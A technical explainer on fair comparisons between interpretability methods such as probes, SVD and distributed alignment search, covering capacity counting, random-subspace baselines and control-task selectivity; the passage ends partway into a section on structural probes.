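# Comparing Interpretability Methods at Matched Dimensionality and Matched Capacity

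## What is being compared, and what makes the comparison unfair?

Interpretability research studies how trained neural networks represent information and produce their outputs. Many interpretability methods select part of a network's internal state and score it, for instance by how accurately a property can be read from that part or how often altering it changes the output in the expected way. Researchers then rank the methods by these scores. The ranking is hard to interpret when one method used more dimensions or had more capacity than another, since either can raise the score.

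A comparison at *matched dimensionality* gives every method the same number of directions to read or replace. A comparison at *matched capacity* uses methods that are equally able to fit arbitrary targets. *Capacity* is how many labelings or counterfactual behaviors a method could fit, regardless of what the network represents.

### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a list of d numbers called the *activation* or hidden state, written h, which can be treated as a point in d-dimensional space. In BERT-base, an older language model used in much of the early work, d is 768.

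A *probe* is a classifier or regressor that a researcher trains on frozen activations to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech. "Frozen" means that the network's own weights stay fixed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, wrote the two commonest kinds as follows:

- linear probe: softmax(Ah + b)
- probe with one hidden layer: softmax(W₂ g(W₁h))

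A, b, W₁ and W₂ are learned parameters, softmax turns raw scores into probabilities, and g sets negative values to zero. The second formula omits the constant terms. When a linear probe separates two classes, its output depends only on the position of h along a single direction. The hidden layer lets a probe respond to combinations of directions that no single weighted sum captures.

### Subspaces and swaps

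A *subspace of rank k* is the set of directions spanned by k orthonormal vectors (vectors of length one at right angles to each other). If these vectors are the columns of a d × k matrix P, then Pᵀh gives the k coordinates of h in the subspace, and PPᵀh is the part of h that lies in the subspace, written as d numbers. The remainder, h − PPᵀh, is the part outside the subspace.

Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds such a subspace without labels. Given a matrix X whose rows are n activations, SVD factors it as X = UΣVᵀ. The first k columns of V span the k-dimensional subspace in which the rows' projections have the largest total squared length. If one subtracts the average activation first, this is the subspace of greatest variance, and the procedure is principal component analysis (PCA). One can also apply SVD to differences between pairs of activations.

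Reading a subspace is one operation; replacing it is another. An *interchange intervention* runs the network on a base input, overwrites all or part of one activation with its value from a run on a source input, and lets the computation continue to the output. With h_b for the base activation and h_s for the source activation, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, write the version for a subspace as

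h_b → h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b).

When P spans the whole space, the right-hand side is just h_s. That case is *whole-state patching*, and it involves no training.

The explainer *What is DAS doing?* uses a subspace made of the second and third coordinates. For a numerical example of the formula with this subspace in four dimensions, let h_b = (1, 2, 3, 4) and h_s = (5, 6, 1, 8). PPᵀ is zero everywhere except for a 1 in the second and third places on its diagonal. The difference h_s − h_b is (4, 4, −2, 4), and PPᵀ keeps (0, 4, −2, 0) of it. Adding this to h_b gives (1, 6, 1, 4). The second and third coordinates come from the source, and the first and fourth from the base.

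Suppose the rest of the network answers "yes" when the second and third coordinates add up to more than 6, and "no" otherwise. The swap raises their sum from 5 to 7, which changes the answer from "no" to "yes". Swapping along the single direction (0, 1, 1, 0)/√2 would have been enough. It turns h_b into (1, 3, 4, 4), whose second and third coordinates also sum to 7, so the answer still changes to "yes" even though no individual coordinate now has its source value.

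Suppose that across many inputs the first coordinate varies far more than the others and independently of them. The first singular vector then points along that coordinate. Swapping only that coordinate gives (5, 2, 3, 4), and the answer stays "no". Swapping along all four singular vectors copies the entire source activation, so the answer becomes "yes". Using more vectors turns SVD's failure on this pair into a success without providing any information about the network.

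### Distributed alignment search

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced *distributed alignment search* (DAS), a way to train the subspace. DAS starts from a causal hypothesis, a small algorithm that the network might implement. In one of the paper's examples, the network is given four objects w, x, y and z, and the right answer is True if (w = x) and (y = z) are both true or both false. The hypothesis is that the network first works out whether w = x and whether y = z, and then compares the two results.

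In the base input (A, A, B, C), w = x is true and y = z is false, so the answer is False. In the source input (D, E, F, F), w = x is false and y = z is true, so the answer is again False. Moving only the value of w = x from source to base makes both equalities false, so the hypothesis predicts True. Copying a whole hidden layer of a simple feed-forward network would bring over the source's answer, False. A subspace passes this test only if swapping it changes the value of w = x and leaves the value of y = z unchanged.

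DAS looks for such a subspace by gradient descent. It applies the intervention, compares the network's output with the predicted output y*, and adjusts P to reduce the loss

−Σ log p(y* | base input, after the swap along P),

summed over pairs of base and source inputs. The network's weights do not move. Geiger and colleagues describe the same step as a rotation: rotate both activations with an orthogonal matrix R, overwrite the first k entries of one with those of the other, and rotate back. The columns of P are then the first k rows of R. R is an example of an *alignment map*, an invertible function that turns an activation into coordinates on which to make the swap; DAS uses a linear one, though the definition also admits nonlinear maps.

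The usual score is *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network's output is the one the causal hypothesis predicts. In standard DAS, the researcher chooses the subspace size k, which requires a manual search (*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, 2026). A later variant, Boundless DAS, learns k along with the rotation (Laird, *Distributed Alignment Search*, 2024).

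### Five differences that can raise a score

The interchange formula works with a direction from any source, so it can put different methods on one scale. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) does this for seven methods, including DAS, a linear probe, PCA and a random draw. It takes one direction from each and swaps activations along it in the same way. This equalizes the number of directions, but four other things can still differ.

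The number of trained parameters can vary independently of the number of directions. Suppose that two probes both read all 768 numbers of an activation and sort words into 45 parts of speech. A linear probe has about 35,000 trained parameters, while a probe with 1,000 hidden units has about 813,000. A random subspace of rank 64 replaces 64 directions but has no trained parameters.

Supervision is the information about the right answer that a method receives. Arora and colleagues count DAS, linear probes and two methods based on class averages as supervised, and PCA, clustering and the random vector as unsupervised. A method can also combine supervised and unsupervised steps. In the *MIB* benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), PCA finds its directions without labels, but a mask trained on the causal hypothesis then selects which of them to swap.

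Even two supervised methods can have different training objectives. A linear probe and DAS may see the same labels, but Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that the probe is fit to the activations, while DAS is fit to the effect of the intervention. They call an objective *effect-seeking* if it keeps rewarding a larger effect, *target-aimed* if it is lowest at some chosen effect, and *representation-only* if it ignores the effect. DAS with the loss above is effect-seeking, while probes and PCA are representation-only. When the final score also measures an effect on the output, DAS has an advantage because it was trained to produce that kind of effect.

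Methods can also differ in tuning effort, meaning how many layers, token positions, learning rates, values of k and random restarts the researcher tried before reporting the best result. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if one algorithm is tuned extensively and another is run with default settings, the comparison measures tuning effort as much as algorithm quality. Giving every method identical settings doesn't fix this. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025), a study of training algorithms for language models, argues that the best settings for one algorithm may be poor for another. Researchers can instead give each method the same opportunity to find good settings, and choose those settings on data separate from the final test.

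A comparison of DAS at 64 directions with the first singular vector, in a network with d = 768, differs in all five respects:

| | DAS, 64 directions | First singular vector |
|---|---|---|
| Directions replaced | 64 | 1 |
| Trained parameters | 64 × 768 = 49,152 numbers, under the orthonormality constraint | none; the vector follows from the activations |
| Supervision | the predicted output for every training pair | none |
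| Objective | make the predicted output likely after the swap | capture as much variation as possible |
| Tuning effort | typically k, learning rate and restarts | one decomposition |

If DAS gets the higher IIA, the gap might come from a better choice of directions, as in the four-dimensional example, where the direction of greatest variation has nothing to do with the answer. It might equally come from replacing 63 more directions, and we can't tell which from the two scores alone.

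Giving SVD 64 directions as well removes only the difference in the first row of the table. The span of the first 64 singular vectors is one of the subspaces DAS could choose, so a perfect search by DAS will match or beat SVD on training loss, whatever the network. Testing on fresh pairs is more informative, since a subspace that merely fits the training pairs may fail on new ones, but DAS still has the advantage of having been trained on the quantity being scored.

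One could reasonably object to treating all five differences as unfair. Supervision and the objective make DAS a different method from SVD, so removing them would leave nothing to compare. Whether an advantage counts as a confounder or a merit depends on what the comparison is meant to show.

### What the comparison is for

Some comparisons are meant to show that the network *contains* a piece of information, others that it *uses* the information, and others that one tool is *more useful in practice* than another.

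Claims that a representation contains some information usually rest on probe accuracy. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, accept probe accuracy as evidence that information is present, and as a way to compare layers or audit a model for sensitive information. They don't accept low accuracy as evidence that information is absent, because the probe may be too weak to extract it. Hewitt and Liang ask whether high accuracy means that the representation encodes the property or that the probe has just learned the task. Probe capacity is therefore the most important thing to match here. One way to measure it is with Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, which have random labels that only the probe itself can learn. The probes should also use the same labeled examples.

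Saying that a model uses information is a stronger claim than saying that the information is present. In the four-dimensional example, the first coordinate might record sentence length. A probe could then read sentence length perfectly, even though the answer depends only on two other coordinates. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), which studies vision models that count objects, treats the presence of information and its use as separate questions. Answering the second requires an intervention on the model. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) credits amnesic probing with making this distinction explicit. Amnesic probing removes the information a probe has found and measures the effect on the model's behavior. Barez and colleagues add that unchanged behavior does not prove the information was unused, since the network may hold a second copy elsewhere.

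When the claim is about what information the network uses, the methods should replace the same number of directions, at the same layer and position, on the same pairs of inputs. The training objective also matters, because a search that rewards changes in the output may find a change that the network would not ordinarily produce. Matching the number of probe parameters is irrelevant if the intervention doesn't use a probe.

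Testing whether a method is useful in practice requires a different kind of matching. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tests whether *sparse autoencoders*, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, help people train better probes. It simulates a practitioner who uses validation data to pick the best of several existing methods, then adds the new method to the set and checks whether test performance improves. Each probing method gets the same data and ten hyperparameter settings to try, but capacity is not matched. Someone who needs a detector for dangerous requests has no reason to reject a nonlinear probe for doing some of the computation itself, provided it still works on new inputs. If that probe outperforms a linear one given the same data and tuning, it is the better detector, but the result doesn't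 establish whether the network encodes "dangerous request" at all.

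## How high can a score go from dimension and capacity alone?

A linear probe that reads enough dimensions can reach 100% training accuracy on labels that have nothing to do with the network. Suppose a researcher takes n activations, keeps k coordinates of each, and labels every one by tossing a fair coin. There are 2ⁿ possible labelings. The function-counting theorem, which the information theorist Thomas Cover published in 1965, gives the number of labelings that a linear classifier can fit without a single error:

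C(n, k) = 2 × [(n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose k−1)].

The classifier assigns a label by the sign of a weighted sum of the k coordinates, so its boundary passes through the origin. The theorem assumes the points are in *general position*, meaning that any k or fewer of them are linearly independent. Points drawn from a continuous distribution such as a Gaussian meet this condition with probability one.

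Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves the formula by adding one point at a time to a labeling of n points that some boundary fits. If one of the fitting boundaries passes through the new point, a slight tilt puts the point on either side, so both labels work for it. Otherwise, only one label works. Forcing the boundary through a given point removes one degree of freedom, so both labels work for C(n, k−1) of the labelings. Therefore C(n+1, k) = C(n, k) + C(n, k−1), and starting from C(1, k) = 2 gives the sum above. Cover and Efron trace the geometry to Steiner, who proved the two- and three-dimensional cases in 1826.

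Dividing C(n, k) by 2ⁿ gives the chance that a linear classifier can fit a random labeling. This is the same as the chance of getting at most k−1 heads in n−1 tosses of a fair coin. For 100 activations:

| Coordinates read (k) | Chance of fitting 100 random labels perfectly |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 40 | about 2% |
| 50 | exactly 50% |
| 60 | about 98% |
| 100 | 100% |

Training accuracy would be higher on 100 singular directions than on 10, even if the labels were random.

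A bias term lets the boundary move off the origin and counts as one more weight, so k+1 replaces k in the formula. For example, the four corners of a square have 16 labelings. A line with a bias has three weights and can fit C(4, 3) = 14 of those labelings. The two it can't fit give opposite corners the same label and adjacent corners different labels.

### Thresholds for a linear probe

A linear classifier can separate half of all random labelings when the number of examples is twice the number of weights. *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964) therefore proposes two patterns per weight as the classifier's natural capacity. The threshold is sharp in high dimensions. A two-way linear probe on BERT-base has 769 weights, including the bias, so its threshold is 1,538 words. It can fit random labels perfectly more than 99.9% of the time with 1,400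 words, but less than 0.1% of the time with 1,700.

The *Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension* is a stricter measure than Cover's capacity. It is the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way, for at least one arrangement of the points. For linear classifiers on k coordinates it is k, or k+1 with a bias, which makes it 769 for the BERT-base probe. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) contrasts the VC dimension with Cover's capacity, which is the number of points beyond which most labelings become impossible for almost every arrangement.

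Häberle and Bölcskei also drop the assumption of general position. If the activations lie in a 50-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space and are otherwise in general position, the count is C(n, 50), and the threshold without a bias falls from 1,536 points to 100. Repeated points also reduce the count, since no classifier can give two identical activations different labels. The number of coordinates is thus an upper limit on the dimension that matters. Counting only the directions that hold, say, 90% of the variance would understate an unregularized probe's capacity, because the probe can put very large weights on directions where the activations vary only slightly.

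All of this concerns training accuracy. No probe can predict random labels assigned independently to new items, so dimension and capacity alone don't produce high scores on a test set of such items. But test items are often not new in the relevant sense. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) pair their part-of-speech probes with control tasks that give each word a random label. The same words appear in the training and test sets, so a probe can score well on the control task by memorizing words. Subtracting that score from the score on the real task gives selectivity. In their tasks on pairs and triples of tokens, no pair or triple appears in both sets, so memorizing them doesn't help.

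*The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025) reports that linear probes for positive and negative emotion were more accurate on held-out emotions in models with more than 2,000 hidden dimensions than in narrower ones. But the comparison is across different models, and wider models are usually larger overall, so it can't separate the effect of more probe coordinates from the effect of a better representation.

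### Equal dimensions, unequal capacity

Cover's theorem also applies to curved boundaries if the classifier is linear in its weights. A quadratic classifier takes a weighted sum of the coordinates, their squares, their pairwise products and a constant. With 10 coordinates, it has 66 weights, compared with 11 for a linear classifier with a bias.

If both classifiers receive the same 10 coordinates of the same 100 activations, with random labels, the linear one can fit the labels perfectly with probability 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ and the quadratic one with probability above 99.9%. So even though the two are matched in dimensionality, a perfect training score from the quadratic classifier would not be evidence of anything about the network.

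The same problem arises with subspaces. Specifying a subspace of rank k in d dimensions takes k(d−k) independent numbers, its *degrees of freedom*. The derivation in *Foundations of Riemannian Geometry for Riemannian Optimization* (2026) starts from a basis matrix P with dk entries:

- Requiring the columns to have length one and be at right angles imposes k(k+1)/2 constraints.
- Rotating the columns within the subspace changes P without changing the subspace, which removes another k(k−1)/2.
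- Together these come to k², leaving dk − k² = k(d−k).

*A Grassmann Manifold Handbook* (Bendokat, Zimmermann and Absil, 2020) reaches the same number of degrees of freedom by starting from rotations of the whole space and removing those that leave the subspace in place. For d = 4,096, a single direction has 4,095 degrees of freedom, a rank-16 subspace has 65,280, and a rank-256 subspace has 983,040. The number peaks at k = d/2, then falls to zero at k = d, where there is only one subspace to choose. Whole-state patching therefore replaces all d dimensions but has no freedom to fit anything.

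Degrees of freedom matter because they control how many meaningfully different subspaces a search can choose from. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that k(d−k) is the dimension factor in bounds on *covering numbers*. A covering number is the smallest number of subspaces one can list so that every possible subspace is within some tolerance of one on the list. Halving the tolerance multiplies this number by roughly 2 to the power k(d−k).

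SVD uses none of this freedom to fit labels, while DAS uses all of it to fit the predicted outputs. A small example shows how much that can buy. Suppose that the rest of the network computes a weighted sum w·h and answers "yes" if it is positive. Swapping along one unit direction p changes the sum by

(w·p)(p·δ), where δ = h_s − h_b.

Suppose a coin toss decides, for each training pair, whether the swap should raise or lower the sum. If w and the differences δ are linearly independent, there is a vector v with v·w = 1 and with v·δ equal to +1 or −1 for each pair, matching the coin tosses. Dividing v by its length gives a direction p that pushes the output the required way on every pair. This works for up to d−1 pairs, or 4,095 pairs when d = 4,096. Some of the pushes may be too small to change the answer, and the pattern won't carry over to new pairs. Still, DAS could find this direction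 at k = 1, whereas the first singular vector pushes each output in a direction unrelated to the coin toss.

Using labels to select principal components gives a researcher more freedom than plain PCA but far less than DAS at rank 16. If the researcher computes 4,096 components without labels and then uses labels to pick 16 of them, the choice is among about 2¹⁴⁸ subspaces. With two possible outcomes per pair, that is too few subspaces to fit every pattern of outcomes on more than 147 pairs.

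### What a random subspace captures

Even without any fitting, a uniformly random subspace of rank k in d dimensions holds, on average, k/d of the squared length of any fixed vector. Wang and colleagues prove this by symmetry. Flipping the sign of a coordinate doesn't change the average of the projection matrix PPᵀ over all random subspaces, so the average's off-diagonal entries are zero. Reordering the coordinates doesn't change it either, so its diagonal entries are equal. Those entries add up to k because PPᵀ always has trace k, so the average is (k/d)I, where I is the identity matrix.

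In a 4,096-dimensional space, the chance share is 0.024% for one direction, 0.39% for 16 and 6.25% for 256. When k is much smaller than d, the standard deviation across random draws is about √(2/k) times this average share. A rank-256 draw will therefore usually land within about half a percentage point of 6.25%, while a single random direction can easily hold several times its expected share or almost nothing.

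Length shrinks by the square root of the factor for squared length, so a projection onto 256 random directions that keeps 6.25% of the squared length keeps about 25% of the length. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) tested this rule at layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, a 768-dimensional model, and found that random projections shrank the separation margin by a factor of √(k/d), as predicted. What the paper calls the behavior subspace kept about as much of the margin as a random subspace of the same size. This comparison showed that the behavior subspace had no special relation to the margin, although the amount it kept might have looked like a finding on its own.

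The same correction applies when comparing subspaces with each other. *Connecting Parameter Magnitudes and Hessian Eigenspaces at Scale using Sketched Methods* (2025) shows that two independent random subspaces of rank k in a d-dimensional space overlap by exactly k/d on average. Overlap here is the average share of a unit vector's squared length, for vectors in one subspace, that lies in the other. If two methods each returned 256 random directions out of 4,096, independently of each other, their subspaces would overlap by about 6% on average.

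Wang and colleagues build the correction into their measure of how much of the gradient of a language model's training loss lies in the subspace that a probe uses for a given concept. Before ranking concepts, they divide each one's share of the gradient's squared length by k/d, the share that k directions would capture by chance in d dimensions. In Pythia-410M, where d = 1,024, a part-of-speech probe with 16 classes defines 15 directions, a grammatical-relation probe with 30 classes defines 29, and a probe that predicts a single number defines one. By chance, these would capture 1.5%, 2.8% and 0.1% of the gradient's squared length, so ranking by the raw share would favor concepts with more classes.

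For swaps, the average of PPᵀ gives a baseline. If the output depends on a weighted sum of the activation, swapping along a random rank-k subspace changes that sum, on average, by k/d of the change from whole-state patching. IIA isn't proportional to k/d in the same way, because an answer flips only when the change crosses a threshold. A swap that produces 6% of the full change might flip no answers, or it might flip many if the base inputs were already close to the threshold. The chance level for IIA therefore has to be measured by running the swap on random subspaces.

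### When more dimensions lower the score

More dimensions don't always help. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, study random search in the space of a network's weights. The geometry is the same for any vector space. Let a be the direction that most improves performance, and let U be a k-dimensional subspace in which one searches by taking random steps of fixed length ρ. The average step makes no progress along a, and the typical amount of movement along it, forward or backward, is

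ρ × ‖P_U a‖ / √k,

where ‖P_U a‖ is the length of the part of a that lies in U. Adding a direction at right angles to a leaves ‖P_U a‖ as it was and increases k, so the signal falls. Each step has a fixed length, and some of it now goes into the useless direction.

If a has length one, a rank-32 subspace that contains all of it gives a signal of 1/√32 = 0.18 per unit of step length. A rank-10 subspace that contains 77% of a's squared length gives √(0.77/10) = 0.28. The rank-10 subspace gives the larger signal whenever it contains more than about 31% of a's squared length.

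Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko tested this on DistilGPT-2 and GPT-2 fitted with small trainable add-ons called LoRA adapters. They trained each model on two tasks, continued on one task until performance on the other collapsed, and then retrained briefly on both. The total weight change during retraining served as the target a. They then drew random steps of equal length inside several subspaces and recorded the gain from the best step, averaged over six runs:

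| Subspace searched | Rank | Share of target's squared length | Predicted signal | Best gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 retraining steps | 10 | 77% | 0.28 | 0.165 |
| All retraining steps | 16 | 100% | 0.25 | 0.134 |
| All retraining steps plus task gradients | 32 | 100% | 0.18 | 0.055 |
| Task gradients only | 16 | 15% | 0.10 | 0.023 |

The formula predicts the order correctly but not the size of the differences. It predicts that the rank-10 subspace will beat the rank-32 one by a factor of about 1.6, but the actual factor was 3. The evidence also comes from only two pairs of tasks, and the order of the top two subspaces varied from run to run.

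The penalty arises because the step length is fixed. Adding independent noise of the same size to every coordinate instead makes the step longer as dimensions are added, but the movement along *a* stays the same. A method can also score higher without having a better subspace by trying more candidates. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko show that the expected gain from the best of N random steps grows roughly as √(2 log N).

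DAS follows a gradient and can avoid useless directions, so there is no reason to expect it to suffer this particular penalty. When Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko confined gradient descent to the same subspaces, the task-gradient subspace gave a gain of 0.052 and the subspace from the first 10 retraining steps gave 0.012, the reverse of their order under random search. They consider that test too artificial to support geometric conclusions, but it shows that the ranking of subspaces can depend on the search method.

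Interchange interventions can get worse with more dimensions for a different reason. The extra directions can copy over information that should stay unchanged under the hypothesis, as copying the whole layer did in the equality task, so IIA can rise with k and then fall.

### Training-set size and parameter counts

These capacities are hard to interpret without the number of training examples. In Cover's formula, the chance of fitting random labels depends mainly on the ratio of examples to weights. A classifier with 50 weights can fit 100 random labels half the time, but 200 almost never. The training set must also be large enough to determine how the classifier labels a new point. Cover calls a new point *ambiguous* if two boundaries that fit the training labels would classify it differently, and his results give this a probability of C(n, k−1)/C(n, k). With 50 weights and randomly labeled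 training points, 84% of new points are ambiguous at n = 100, 32% at n = 200 and 5% at n = 1,000.

The risk of overfitting in DAS depends on the number of training pairs relative to the subspace's degrees of freedom. With d = 4,096 and k = 16, the subspace has 65,280 degrees of freedom, while 1,000 pairs with two possible outcomes each impose at most 1,000 yes-or-no conditions on it. Giving SVD the same 1,000 pairs doesn't make the comparison even, because SVD doesn't use labels and so can't overfit to them.

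Small samples can also make data look low-dimensional, because n vectors span at most n dimensions. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko used a few dozen batches of data to estimate how many dimensions the gradients for a task occupy in Qwen language models. The estimates ranged from single digits to the low teens. They then replaced every gradient with a random vector of the same length and repeated the estimate. For one 3-billion-parameter model, the real gradients occupied clearly fewer dimensions than the random vectors, but for a 7-billion-parameter model the two estimates were nearly identical. Of the figures here, only the k/d share of a random subspace doesn't depend on sample size, because that subspace isn't fitted to data.

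Parameter counts are easier to report than any of these quantities, but they are only a rough guide to capacity. Some parameters are redundant. A two-class softmax probe has two weight vectors, but only their difference affects the prediction. Stacking a second linear layer on a linear probe adds parameters but no new decision boundaries. A classifier with few parameters can also have high capacity. The classifier that outputs 1 when sin(ωx) is positive and 0 otherwise has one parameter, ω, but its VC dimension is infinite, because one can choose ω to fit any labeling of arbitrarily many suitably placed points.

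Training can also leave a parameter partly unused. Wang and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the log-probability of a token, which averaged −6.93 in their data. The bias should have absorbed this average, but at their learning rate it could move only about 1.46 during training. On Pythia-410M, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.91 with the true values, yet R² (the share of variance explained, which is negative when a probe does worse than always guessing the mean) was −2.99. Subtracting the average from the targets before training raised R² to 0.83 with the same number of parameters.

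## How should a linear probe be compared with a nonlinear one?

A nonlinear probe often scores higher than a linear one on the same activations. It may be using information in the activations that the linear probe missed, or it may have learned more of the task itself. Control tasks help distinguish these explanations.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A *word type* is a distinct word, and each of its occurrences in a text is a token. For part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags, Hewitt and Liang build the control task as follows:

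1. List every word type in the corpus.
2. Draw one random tag for each type, using the tag frequencies of the real data.
3. Give every occurrence of a word the tag drawn for its type, whatever the sentence.
4. Train a fresh probe of the same design on these labels, with the same activations as input.
5. Measure its accuracy on held-out text.

If "run" is randomly assigned the adverb tag, it counts as an adverb in both "they run" and "a long run". To score well on this control task, the probe has to identify the word from its activation and memorize the tag assigned to it. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

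At best, a probe on the control task correctly labels all held-out tokens whose word types occurred in training and performs at chance on the rest. Memorizing words also helps with real tagging, since many words nearly always have the same tag.

Hewitt and Liang also built a control for dependency edge prediction, where the real task is to find each word's parent in the sentence's grammatical tree. The control randomly assigns each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word. Because the probe has to memorize one of three rules for each word type, rather than one of 45 tags, selectivity on this task is not on the same scale as selectivity on tagging.

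### Similar accuracy, different amounts of memorization

Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes on the first contextual layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, using 39,832 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a grammatically annotated corpus. The nonlinear probes had 1,000 units in each hidden layer. For dependency edges, they used a *bilinear* probe instead of a linear one. It scores a word's candidate parent by a weighted sum of products between the coordinates of the two words' activations.

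| Probe | Tagging: real | Control | Selectivity | Dependency edges: real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | – | – | – |
| Bilinear | – | – | – | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

On tagging, one hidden layer adds 0.1 points of real accuracy and 21.6 points of control accuracy. Memorization could easily account for so small a gain. On dependency edges, the hidden layer adds 3.3 points of real accuracy and 10.6 points of control accuracy, so the cause is less clear. The negative selectivity means only that the probe found the random rules easier than the grammar. (The paper's text gives the bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7 at this point, but that figure belongs to a version trained with dropout.)

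### Equal weight counts, unequal capacity

ELMo's activations have 1,024 numbers, so the linear tagger has 46,080 weights and the tagger with one hidden layer has 1,069,000, not counting biases. An obvious way to correct for this difference is to give both probes the same number of weights.

One can do this by restricting the linear probe's 45 × 1,024 weight matrix to rank 10. The matrix then becomes a product LR, where R reduces the activation to 10 numbers and L turns these into 45 tag scores. A nonlinear probe with 10 hidden units has matrices of exactly the same shapes:

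- rank-10 linear probe: softmax(LRh), with 10 × 1,024 + 45 × 10 = 10,690 weights
- probe with 10 hidden units: softmax(W₂ g(W₁h)), with 10 × 1,024 + 45 × 10 = 10,690 weights

The only difference is g, which sets negative values to zero. Biases add 45 parameters to the linear probe and 55 to the nonlinear one. Hewitt and Liang report the following results for tagging:

| Probe | Real | Control | Selectivity |
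|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The nonlinear probe memorizes 16.6 points more of the control task than the linear probe, with the same number of weights. Redundant weights don't explain the gap. In the linear probe, L can undo any invertible mixing of the 10 intermediate numbers, so 100 weights are redundant. In the nonlinear probe, only 10 are redundant, because the hidden units can be rescaled. The linear probe therefore has 10,590 effective weights and the nonlinear probe has 10,680, a difference of less than 1%.

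The nonlinear probe's extra capacity comes from g, which switches off each hidden unit for some words. Different words therefore pass through different weighted sums, so the boundary between two tags can bend, whereas the linear probe's boundary is always flat. The nonlinear probe can also reproduce the linear probe's outputs on any finite dataset, by using biases large enough that no unit switches off. It can therefore fit every labeling that the linear probe can fit, as well as some that the linear probe can't.

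The paper is inconsistent about the size of this nonlinear probe, giving 10 hidden units in the caption to its results but 45 in one sentence of the text. With 45 units, the probe would have 48,105 weights, about 4% more than the full-rank linear probe, whose control accuracy is 71.2%. At either size, the nonlinear probe scores at least 9 points higher on the control task than a linear probe with a similar number of weights, so matching parameter counts does not match capacity.

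### Matching on control accuracy

A better comparison matches the two kinds of probe on control accuracy. For each kind, the researcher varies a setting that limits capacity, such as rank, the number of hidden units or *weight decay* (a penalty on large weights), and at each value trains one probe on the real task and another on the control task. The researcher then picks a value for each kind so that the two have about the same control accuracy on validation data, and compares their accuracy on the real task using test data.

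Hewitt and Liang's tabulated tagging results don't allow a comparison at matched control accuracy, because the linear probes score between 64.0% and 71.2% on the control task and the nonlinear ones between 80.6% and 94.1%. Matching them would require a more restricted nonlinear probe. Hewitt and Liang tried 2 and 4 hidden units, but they only plotted those results.

The dependency results do contain a near match:

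| Probe | Weight decay | Real | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 0.01 | 91.0 | 83.1 |
| One hidden layer | 0.1 | 90.5 | 84.3 |

When the probes' control accuracies differ by only 1.2 points, the nonlinear probe's 3.3-point lead becomes a 0.5-point deficit. That deficit is too small to rank the two probes, especially because Hewitt and Liang picked the settings by hand and gave no margins of error.

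A probe with two hidden layers of 50 units still reaches 92.8% on the real task, 1.8 points above the bilinear probe. Hewitt and Liang infer that a bilinear function can't extract some of the information about grammatical trees. They may be right, but this probe's control accuracy is 89.8%, 6.7 points above the bilinear probe's, so the two probes aren't matched in capacity.

### Which limits reduce memorization

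Hewitt and Liang tried six ways of limiting capacity, if one counts rank and hidden size separately:

| Limit | Values tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of the weight matrix | 2 to 45 for tagging, 5 to 100 for dependency edges | Worked: rank 10 raised the linear tagger's selectivity from 26.0 to 33.0 |
| Number of hidden units | the same | Worked: selectivity rose with little loss of real accuracy |
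| Number of training sentences | 4,000 and 400 | Worked for tagging, but cut real accuracy on dependency edges |
| Weight decay | 0.01 to 10 | Worked at some values, especially for dependency edges |
| Dropout | rates of 0.2 to 0.8 | Did not work consistently for nonlinear probes |
| Early stopping | 1,500 to 50,000 training steps | Had little effect on tagging, though it helped nonlinear dependency probes |

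Dropout, which zeroes randomly chosen inputs or hidden units during training, was the most popular of these methods at the time. At a rate of 0.4, it slightly raised the control accuracy of the tagger with one hidden layer, and selectivity fell from 4.5 to 4.1. Dropout probably didn't help because people use it to narrow the gap between training and test accuracy, and that gap is already small in a control task. The same words appear in both sets, so a tag memorized in training is also correct in the test set.

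The bilinear probe was an exception. Dropout cut its control accuracy from 82.4% to 73.7% and raised its selectivity to 16.7. The hand-picked setting reached a selectivity of only 7.9 for this probe, although Hewitt and Liang write that their hand-picked settings were considerably more selective than dropout in all cases.

Using fewer training sentences helps with tagging because a probe needs fewer examples to learn a general rule than to memorize thousands of unrelated word–tag pairs. Two probes trained on different amounts of data therefore aren't matched in capacity, even if their architectures are identical.

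### Nonlinearity without extra parameters

Another approach is to make a probe nonlinear without adding any parameters. The *structural probe* learns a matrix B and uses the squared distance

D = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

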